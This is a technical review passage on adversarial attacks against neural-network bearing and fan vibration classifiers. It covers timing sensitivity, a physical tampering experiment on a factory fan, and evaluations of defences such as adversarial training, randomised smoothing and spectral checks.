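| The path to the sensor reproduces every frequency exactly | The housing and the sensor's mounting strengthen some frequencies and weaken others | Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues moved a sensor, but computed no perturbation |
| Nothing filters the signal afterwards | Recording equipment and software often do | No published test |

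The recording conditions also make the attack easier. Lee and colleagues ran their own rig at a constant 900 rpm, recorded for five minutes and discarded the first and last minute.

### How a shift of two samples can undo the attack

In the linear example from the earlier sections, a perturbation with the right sign at every sample shifts the score by 1.02. The example also shows how strongly a perturbation's effect depends on its timing.

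If the correct signs follow a 3 kHz pattern sampled at 12 kHz, each cycle lasts four samples and the signs run plus, plus, minus, minus. If the perturbation arrives one sample late, half of the signs are wrong and the effect cancels. If it arrives two samples late, every sign is wrong, so the score moves by 1.02 in the other direction and the correct diagnosis becomes more secure. A two-sample delay is 0.17 milliseconds, during which a shaft at 1,750 rpm turns less than two degrees.

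Slower patterns tolerate more delay.

| Frequency of the sign pattern | Samples per cycle at 12 kHz | No delay | 1 sample late | 2 samples late | 3 samples late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 Hz | 24 | 1.02 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 1 kHz | 12 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 1.5 kHz | 8 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| 3 kHz | 4 | 1.02 | 0 | −1.02 | 0 |

A real gradient mixes many frequencies, so its effect would fade less regularly, with the high-frequency components fading first. Those components may matter most for bearings, whose bursts often ring at several kilohertz. The delay would also change over time, by 1.2 samples every second if the attacker's clock and the sensor's clock differed by one part in 10,000.

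A linear score ties each weight to a fixed position in the window, so it is more sensitive to alignment than a convolutional network. If someone alters a stored recording and the monitoring system then cuts it at a different point, the perturbation still lines up with the bursts, but both sit at a new position in the window. WDCNN's first-layer filters advance 16 samples at a time. A window that starts 16 samples later gives nearly the same filter outputs, shifted by one place, so the attack might well survive. But if the window starts five samples later, the filters cover stretches of the signal that the attack was not designed for. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters, although the test would need only the existing recordings and a random starting point for each window.

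### Speed, scaling and filtering

A perturbation prepared in advance also has to match the machine's speed. In the CWRU recordings, the motor slows from 1,797 to 1,720 rpm as the load rises, and the gap between outer-race impacts at 12 kHz grows from about 112 samples to 117. A perturbation prepared without load and added at full load would be misaligned by five samples at the second impact and by about 90 at the end of the window. Even a 0.1% change in speed, less than 2 rpm, causes a two-sample misalignment by the end of the window, enough to invert a 3 kHz pattern there.

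Scaling each window by its own peak changes the perturbation's strength but not its timing. If a knock elsewhere in the plant doubles a window's peak, a perturbation added before scaling ends up half as large as it would have been without the knock, and in the linear example it has half the effect.

Filtering removes the fastest parts of the perturbation. The simplest smoothing filter replaces each sample with the average of itself and the previous one. This completely removes a perturbation that alternates between +ε and −ε at every sample, which is a 6 kHz pattern at this sampling rate. A smooth 3 kHz wave keeps 71% of its height, and a 1 kHz wave keeps 97%. Recording equipment usually has a steeper filter that suppresses everything above half the sampling rate and also weakens a band just below that limit.

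An attacker who knew the filter could allow for it when calculating the perturbation, much as Carlini and Wagner computed gradients through a speech system's frequency features. The housing is harder to allow for because it delays and weakens each frequency differently, and the attacker would have to measure its response on the machine. Kurakin and colleagues tested a comparable step for images by printing adversarial images and photographing them. The equivalent for vibration would be to compute a perturbation, apply it to a running machine and record the result with an accelerometer.

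### Five changes to a factory fan

In the most realistic experiment so far, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues worked on one of ten ventilation fans at a fibre factory in Xanthi, Greece, and used no computed perturbation. They define a physical adversarial attack as any mechanical intervention, deliberate or accidental, that changes the equipment or the sensor set-up. This is much broader than the usual meaning of an adversarial example.

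During scheduled production stops, they made five reversible changes to the fan and its 7.5-kilowatt motor:

- moving the vibration sensor by about 5 mm and turning it by about 15 degrees
- loosening a bolt at the foot of the motor
- fitting a new bearing on a shaft that an earlier bearing had worn, so that it sat off-centre
- loosening the bolts of the bearing housing
- attaching a small magnet to the impeller, the bladed wheel that moves the air

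They then tested four networks they had already trained on real faults from the plant: ResNet50-1D (a deep convolutional network), CNN-1D, a BiLSTM, and a BiLSTM with an attention mechanism, which weights some time steps more than others. The networks classify the machine's condition as normal operation, a bearing fault, an unbalanced impeller or a cracked support.

Once a minute, the sensor records four seconds of vibration at 25 kHz, and software reduces these 100,000 samples to four numbers: RMS acceleration, peak acceleration, RMS velocity and crest factor. These four, plus motor speed, temperature and current, make up the seven features in each reading. The networks receive these readings instead of the raw waveform. The convolutional networks take 50 consecutive readings as input and the recurrent ones take ten.

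The table gives the results for ResNet50-1D.

| Change | Most frequent diagnosis | Share of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor moved | Normal | 50.4% |
| Motor foot loosened | Cracked support | 66.9% |
| Bearing off-centre on the worn shaft | Normal | 68.7% |
| Bearing housing loosened | Bearing fault | 61.2% |
| Weight added to the impeller | Unbalanced impeller | 89.3% |

With the sensor moved, the network also diagnosed a cracked support in 35.8% of its predictions.

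### The confusion index

To compare the networks, Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues propose the Mean Confusion Impact Index (MCII). For each change, they take the share of predictions that went to the most frequent diagnosis, and they average these shares:

MCII = (1/n) × (max₁ + max₂ + … + maxₙ)

Here n is the number of changes and maxᵢ is the largest share under change i. For ResNet50-1D, the five shares in the table average 67.3%. The other networks score 67.8% (CNN-1D), 70.0% (BiLSTM) and 71.7% (BiLSTM with attention). Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues treat a lower score as a sign of robustness, so they chose ResNet50-1D as the basis for their defence.

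The index measures how concentrated the diagnoses are, regardless of whether they are right. A network that spread its predictions evenly over the four classes would get the best possible score, 25%, but would be useless. The four networks' scores also differ by only 4.4 percentage points over five changes to one machine.

### Was the network wrong?

A magnet on one side of an impeller unbalances it, so the network's most consistent "confusion", at 89.3%, is arguably its most accurate diagnosis. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues designed the changes to reproduce the vibration of faults that had occurred repeatedly on this equipment, so a network trained on those faults should recognise them.

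The two loosened fittings are similar. The networks have no class for a loose motor foot or a loose bearing housing, and the nearest labels are a cracked support and a bearing fault. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues count these results as false alarms, since nothing has cracked or worn out. A plant that ordered a new support on this evidence would waste money, but a mechanic inspecting the support would probably find the loose bolt.

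An off-centre bearing, badly fitted on a worn shaft, is a defect that needs repair, but the network classified the machine as normal in more than two thirds of its predictions. It had never been trained on this defect, though, and a classifier can miss a new kind of fault without any attack.

Moving the sensor comes closest to an adversarial attack, because it alters the measurement but not the machine. If the fan was healthy at the time, "normal" was the right answer, and the network was wrong in the other 49.6% of predictions. The index still counts the correct 50.4% toward its measure of confusion. Even so, the result shows that moving the sensor a few millimetres and rotating it slightly can greatly affect a diagnosis. This also makes an attack harder, because the attacker would have to predict how a computed perturbation changes on its way to the sensor.

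The experiment doesn't show whether gradient-based attacks would work on this fan. A classifier that takes seven summary features gives an attacker much less to exploit than one that takes raw samples. A window of 50 readings contains 350 numbers, so a gradient-sign perturbation in the linear example could have at most about 19 times the effect of random noise of equal size, compared with 45 times for 2,048 samples. Someone who altered the vibration would also have to change its RMS, peak or velocity appreciably, and a perturbation 17 dB below the vibration raises the RMS by only about 1%. But an average over four seconds hardly depends on exact timing, so a shift of a few samples would not defeat an attack that did change these features.

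### The retrained classifier

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues also tested a defence against the five changes. They kept the layers of ResNet50-1D that extract features from the readings, replaced the final classifier, and trained the new one on labelled data from both the real faults and the five changes. They compared five replacements: a random forest, which averages many decision trees; LightGBM and XGBoost, which build trees one after another to correct earlier errors; a support vector machine; and logistic regression.

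| Final classifier | Accuracy | MCII | Training time | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.53% | 0.14% | 113 s | 276 MB |
| LightGBM | 96.30% | 0.90% | 21 s | 3 MB |
| XGBoost | 95.25% | 1.37% | 26 s | 3 MB |
| Support vector machine | 94.81% | 2.30% | 4,435 s | 9 MB |
| Logistic regression | 91.78% | 4.88% | 143 s | 8 KB |

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues prefer the random forest because it stayed steady, while LightGBM had occasional spikes in errors on the loosened motor foot and bearing housing. But LightGBM takes up only about a ninetieth as much space, which matters on a small controller.

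The fall in MCII from 67.3% to 0.14% is less impressive than it looks, because much of it comes from adding labels for the five changes. Before retraining, the changes had no labels of their own, so every prediction counted as confusion. Afterwards, the classifier could give each change its own label, and only predictions of the wrong class counted.

The accuracy may also overstate how well the classifier would work on another day. The recordings of the off-centre bearing cover one stretch of about 16 days, and Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues don't explain how they divided the data between training and testing. If neighbouring readings went into both sets, the classifier could recognise that period by its motor temperature or load, much as bearing classifiers can recognise a particular bearing. They acknowledge other limits, including a single fan, one training run per classifier and the cost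 of collecting labelled attack data. They tested the classifier only on the five changes it had trained on, so its response to a sixth is unknown.

### Other physical tests, and incidents

A few other experiments have attacked monitoring systems physically, but with different targets. *Data Poisoning Attack against Neural Network-Based On-Device Learning Anomaly Detector* (2024) describes a test in which researchers physically falsified an accelerometer's readings while a detector was learning a machine's normal vibration. The detector then accepted abnormal vibration as normal. This shows that an attacker can influence an accelerometer without touching the data files. But the researchers only had to imitate a general pattern of vibration during training, which takes far less precision than matching thousands of signs in one window.

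In 2026, the French research institute CEA-List reported a training-time attack on a network that uses piezoelectric sensors to find defects in a metal plate (*SHM*). *Cyber-Physical Fault Diagnosis of Three-Phase Induction Motors Under Coordinated Network Attacks* (2026) covers attacks on the drive system of a laboratory motor. Such attacks can make the motor itself run abnormally, in which case the vibration is real and the difficulty is finding its cause.

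There appears to be no public record of anyone using an adversarial example against a vibration classifier in a plant, but this is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary missed fault. An operator whose bearing broke after weeks of "healthy" diagnoses would probably blame the network or the sensor, unless someone had kept an untouched copy of the signal.

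## Which defences have been tested, and how well?

Retraining a network on attacked windows is the best-supported defence for vibration classifiers. In one CWRU study it raised average accuracy under attack from 14% to 68%, with perturbations below 1% of the signal's range. The evidence for adding a normalisation layer is much weaker, and published tests rarely describe an attacker who knows about the defence. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but nobody seems to have published a test of it on vibration.

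### A normalisation layer before AlexNet

Targeted PGD forced the chosen diagnosis far more often on AlexNet than on the other five networks that Chen and Yan attacked. The other five all contained batch normalisation, so Chen and Yan concluded that normalisation protects a network. They placed such a layer before AlexNet's first convolutional layer. The layer processes a batch of values as follows:

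1. Compute the mean μ and the standard deviation s of the batch.
2. Subtract μ from each value and divide the result by s.
3. Multiply by γ and add b, two numbers that the network learns during training.

In one line, a sample x becomes y = γ × (x − μ)/s + b.

Chen and Yan report that AlexNet resisted both FGSM and PGD better with this layer. When they removed normalisation from the other networks, attacks succeeded more often, by varying amounts. They argue that scaling windows to between 0 and 1 leaves only small differences between them, which the layer amplifies so that the network can use them to separate the classes.

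But the layer amplifies the perturbation by the same factor. Suppose the scaled vibration swings 0.1 either side of 0.5, and the perturbation moves each sample by 0.05. If s is 0.1 and γ is 1, the layer increases the swing to 1 and the perturbation to 0.5, so the perturbation is still half the size of the vibration. After training, μ, s, γ and b are constants, so the layer and the convolution after it are equivalent to a single convolution with rescaled weights. Any real gain in robustness must therefore come from training, which may produce different weights when the layer is present.

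Chen and Yan's own success rates also give the defence little support.

| Network | Batch normalisation | FGSM, any error | PGD, any error | PGD, chosen diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | 65.80% | 96.40% | 96.50% |
| WDCNN | Yes | 97.50% | 99.90% | 29.55% |
| LeNet | Yes | 79.95% | 99.95% | 9.95% |
| Residual network | Yes | 92.25% | 95.20% | 31.25% |
| CNN1d | Yes | 85.55% | 94.25% | 0% |
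| BiLSTM | Yes | 81.45% | 92.15% | 5.45% |

Under untargeted PGD, the five normalised networks failed on 92% to 99.95% of windows, and AlexNet failed on 96.40%, in the middle of that range. AlexNet was the hardest network to fool with untargeted FGSM, even though its perturbation had about 1.5 times the energy of those used on most of the other networks. Only the last column favours normalisation, and it includes the CNN1d result, where the attack probably malfunctioned.

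Normalisation could even cause such a malfunction if the attack code used the current batch's mean and standard deviation while the test used the stored ones.

Chen and Yan don't say whether they recomputed the attack with the new layer in place. If they reused perturbations from the unprotected AlexNet, they tested a transfer attack, which is usually easier to resist.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the recorded windows. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause:

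minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δᵢ is the change to sample i. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a large network, so training usually approximates it with PGD. For each batch, PGD alters the windows using the current weights, and the weights are then updated to lower the loss on the altered windows. With 20 PGD steps, each update takes about 21 backpropagation passes instead of one.

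For example, the linear score from the earlier sections has 2,048 weights of 0.01, and an attack with ε = 0.05 shifts it by 1.02. The same attack shifts a score that uses only 100 samples, with weights of 0.045, by only 0.23, although random noise affects both scores equally. Adversarial training favours the score with fewer samples, provided those samples carry enough information about the fault, while training with random noise favours neither.

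Some fault-diagnosis studies use the term "adversarial training" for work on noise, so their results concern robustness to noise rather than to attacks. *Adversarial training of multi-scale channel attention network for enhanced robustness* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2024) adds noise to the training data and adapts it as training proceeds. The network reached 99.44% accuracy on CWRU at −3 dB, where the noise has twice the power of the signal. On the Paderborn recordings at 0 dB, the training improved the accuracy of various networks by an average of 36.42%. *A Robust Wavelet-integrated Residual Network for Fault Diagnosis of Machines* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2023) adds adversarial noise during training to make its network more robust to noise.

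Habibollahi Najaf Abadi tested retraining as a defence. He perturbed 20% of the training data with FGSM at a budget of 0.03, retrained his classifiers, which take summary statistics as input, and attacked them with FGSM at budgets from 0.01 to 0.05. Retraining improved the scores at every budget. The method also works for decision trees and other classifiers without a usable gradient, because the perturbations come from a separate source network.

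He also suggests combining several kinds of classifier, since they make different mistakes. At a budget of 0.03, a majority vote would have corrected the random forest's many false alarms, because the small neural network and the decision tree raised none. The vote would help less with inner-race faults. The random forest and the decision tree each misdiagnosed about 180 of some 1,640 inner-race stretches as outer-race faults, and where their errors coincide, the two would outvote the neural network.

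Ayas, Ayas and Djouadi (2022), in *Projected Gradient Descent Adversarial Attack and Its Defense*, tested a residual network that diagnoses rolling bearings. A white-box PGD attack lowered its average accuracy from 99.98% to 61.25%, and adversarial training then made it more robust. The abstract gives neither the attack budget nor the accuracy after retraining, so it is evidence that adversarial training helped, but not of how much.

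### How much accuracy did SCS-JPGD recover?

*SCS-JPGD* gives the most detailed figures for adversarial training on vibration. Training minimises the sum of the losses on clean and attacked windows, so the network keeps learning from unaltered signals. The task and the attack, which has a budget of 0.009, are the same as in the earlier test of the undefended network.

| Motor speed | Accuracy on clean windows | Accuracy under attack | Gain under attack over the undefended network, in percentage points |
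|---|---|---|---|
| 1,730 rpm | 90.34% | 66.72% | 62.3 |
| 1,750 rpm | 93.42% | 60.36% | 52.3 |
| 1,772 rpm | 94.24% | 74.01% | 34.2 |
| 1,797 rpm | 99.80% | 69.47% | 67.6 |
| Mean | 94.45% | 67.64% | 54.1 |

The abstract of *SCS-JPGD* gives an average accuracy of 84.6% after adversarial samples are added, but all four results under attack are lower. The figure matches the mean of the clean and attacked accuracies at 1,797 rpm, (99.80 + 69.47)/2, so it probably includes clean samples. The average under attack is about 68%, so nearly one attacked window in three is still misdiagnosed.

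Adversarial training raised the bearing network's accuracy on clean windows by 8 to 23 points, although the defence usually lowers it. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, for example, PGD training lowered one network's clean accuracy from 90% to 77–78% on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical process. Some of the bearing network's improvement may be due to the undefended version's poor training.

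The comparison with other methods is hard to interpret. *SCS-JPGD* lists LeNet, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and a convolutional network, each under FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and describes these as different kinds of adversarial training. But each network's clean accuracy is identical in all four cases, for instance 95.96% for LeNet. Four separate training runs are very unlikely to agree to two decimal places, so the labels may instead refer to four test attacks on one trained network. In that case, LeNet scored 57.98% under FGSM and 58.91% under PGD, which again suggests that PGD was poorly tuned. If the labels do refer to training methods, the new method beats the best alternative by only 0.04 points on AlexNet, 1.3 on LeNet and 3.2 on ResNet-18.

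The result also depends on the settings. The 69.47% at 1,797 rpm comes from the best of ten combinations of learning rate, budget and step size. At a slightly larger budget of 0.01, accuracy under attack ranged from 51.43% to 66.60%. At 0.05, it fell to zero when the attack's steps were large enough, even though the model had been trained with the same budget.

One reason may be that the printed training algorithm uses a single gradient step. A network can learn to resist that step but remain vulnerable to many smaller ones, as Mądry and colleagues found with image classifiers. Training with multi-step PGD at 0.05 would test this explanation.

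Adversarial training at one perturbation budget may not protect a network at other budgets. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a network trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.1 was unprotected at both 0.05 and 0.2. The attacker chooses the size of the perturbation, so a defence should be tested over a range of budgets.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker with full access to a protected system knows both its weights and its defence, and computes the gradient through the whole system, including any added layer, filter or detector. Testing the defence with perturbations computed for the unprotected network therefore shows only how well it works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

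Suppose a defence rounds every scaled sample to the nearest 0.1 before the network processes it. A tiny change to a sample of 0.52 leaves the rounded value at 0.5, so the gradient with respect to that sample is zero. FGSM and PGD use this gradient to alter the signal, so they change nothing and the network seems immune to them.

An informed attacker instead takes the gradient at the rounded values and uses its signs to change the original samples. With a budget of 0.05, the sample at 0.52 moves to 0.57 and rounds to 0.6 rather than 0.5, so the network receives a change of 0.1, twice the budget. A sample at 0.47 moves to 0.52 and still rounds to 0.5. If the samples are spread evenly between the rounding points, half change by 0.1 and half don't change, so the average change is 0.05, the same as without rounding.

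Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced the term "obfuscated gradients" for such hidden gradients in 2018 and broke several published image defences that depended on them. Defensive distillation also hides gradients, by training a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. This tends to make the second network so confident that its gradients vanish. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence on images with a logit-based loss. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, it protected against FGSM and PGD but not against other kinds of attack.

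A reader should suspect hidden gradients if a transfer attack from another network does more damage than a white-box attack, or if random changes within the budget cause errors that PGD misses. Neither should happen if the white-box attack works properly, because an attacker with the weights can do anything that an attacker without them can.

Adversarial training is easier to test than most defences because the defence is entirely in the network's weights. An informed attacker only has to run PGD on the retrained network, preferably with many steps, several random starts and a loss based on logits.

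None of the vibration studies clearly describes testing its defence against an attack adapted to the defended network. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi computed his perturbations on a source network and doesn't report an attack adapted to the retrained classifiers. *SCS-JPGD* doesn't specify which network its test perturbations came from, although the zero accuracy at a budget of 0.05 suggests they came from the retrained network. Ayas and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, which would be a fair test if they recomputed the attack after retraining. Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues tested their defence only against the five mechanical changes they had trained it on.

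### Randomised smoothing

Xin and colleagues use randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies of a window and gives a guarantee against small perturbations. Such a perturbation can change only a limited share of the votes because the noise largely masks it. This limit follows from the mathematics of Gaussian noise, so it holds for every attack of that size, even one designed with full knowledge of the defence.

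In the worst case, all the votes that the winner doesn't get go to a single rival class, and Xin and colleagues' radius simplifies to

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is again the standard deviation of the noise and p the winner's vote share. At σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16.

The radius limits the perturbation's total size (the square root of its energy), while a budget ε limits the change to each sample. If all 2,048 samples change by ε, the total size is 45.25 × ε. Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used ε = 0.1, which allows a total size of 4.5, almost four times the guaranteed radius of 1.16. The largest ε the guarantee covers is 1.16/45.25, or about 0.026.

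The table extends this calculation to other noise levels, assuming a vote share of 99%, windows scaled from −1 to 1, and a peak five times the RMS.

| Noise σ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Guaranteed radius | Largest ε covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 dB | 0.23 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | −2 dB | 0.58 | 0.013 |
| 0.5 | −8 dB | 1.16 | 0.026 |
| 1 | −14 dB | 2.33 | 0.051 |
| 1.95 | −20 dB | 4.5 | 0.10 |

More noise gives a wider guarantee but makes the signal harder to classify, a trade-off that *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) describes for smoothed classifiers in general. Bearing classifiers may be well suited to smoothing, since researchers already train them in heavy noise. LSR-Net averaged 96.5% accuracy at −8 dB, though on a task with only three classes. If a network kept a 95% vote share at σ = 0.5, the guarantee would cover the perturbation budget of *SCS-JPGD*, which is 0.018 on this scale. Covering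 ε = 0.1 would take noise with about 100 times the energy of the vibration, which would probably make the classifier useless.

In practice, the system has to estimate the vote share from a finite number of copies. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives the standard procedure:

1. Classify a small set of noisy copies to guess the winning class.
2. Classify a larger set and count the votes for that class.
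3. Compute a lower limit for the true vote share at a chosen confidence level.
4. If the limit is above one half, output the class and the radius. Otherwise output no diagnosis.

If all the noisy copies of a window get the same diagnosis, the lower limit on that diagnosis's probability, at 99.9% confidence, is 93.3% for 100 copies, 99.3% for 1,000 and 99.93% for 10,000. At σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.75, 1.23 and 1.60 respectively. WDCNN takes 0.7 milliseconds per window, so 1,000 copies take 0.7 seconds, about four times as long as the 12 kHz window lasts. That would be fast enough for a machine that needs a diagnosis every minute, and a graphics processor could classify many copies at once.

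Smoothing has worked on large image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the 2019 paper on which the procedure is based, reports that one network had a guaranteed accuracy of 49% on ImageNet photographs for perturbations of total size up to 0.5. In *Boosting Certificate Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) found that smoothing performed only modestly on time series, with weak guarantees on datasets where the classifier was already fragile. They widened the guaranteed radius with a self-ensemble, which makes the margin between classes vary less and so raises the lower limit on the vote share. A self-ensemble also takes less computation than an ensemble of separately trained networks.

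A guarantee for vibration would need careful wording because it covers changes to the scaled window. If the attacker's changes to the raw signal also alter the scale, the scaled window may change by more than the perturbation itself. A fixed scale for the machine would remove this problem. The guarantee also applies to whatever diagnosis the network gives, even a wrong one.

### Detecting an altered signal

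A plant could also keep its classifier unchanged and check whether the signal looks tampered with. *DFDAN* (2024) describes an auxiliary network with two branches, one for features that stay the same under attack and one for features that the perturbation changes. If the network detects an attack, it tries to remove the perturbation by reconstructing the signal using its frequency content. The developers trained the network on adversarial examples near the decision boundary, so that it wouldn't depend on one type of attack, and tested it on public datasets. An informed attacker could still include the auxiliary network in the gradient calculation, as Sokerin and colleagues did with their detector, to look for a perturbation that fools both networks.

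A check that doesn't use a neural network gives the attacker no network gradient to follow. Software could compare each signal's spectrum with the one that usually accompanies its diagnosis. This would expose Lee and colleagues' FGSM and PGD examples, which lacked the peaks of a healthy machine, but it would work less well against FITA, which adds those peaks. Kim and colleagues propose spectral defences as future work, but neither group tested one.

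A check based on envelope analysis is harder to evade, because the tallest bursts largely survive the perturbation. At 1,750 rpm, a pit in the outer race of the CWRU drive-end bearing should produce about 105 bursts a second, and one in the inner race about 158. Software can look for these rates and raise a warning if the network outputs "healthy" while bursts still repeat strongly at one of them. Weak faults might escape the check even without an attack.

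A second accelerometer could help if its readings travel to the server by a separate route. The two diagnoses would then disagree if an attacker altered one sensor's data, or if someone moved one sensor, as in the fan experiment. If both sensors feed the same embedded device, an attacker who controls the device can alter both signals. The CWRU recordings include data from a drive-end and a fan-end accelerometer, so researchers could use them to measure the false-warning rate, which is how often the two diagnoses disagree on unaltered windows.
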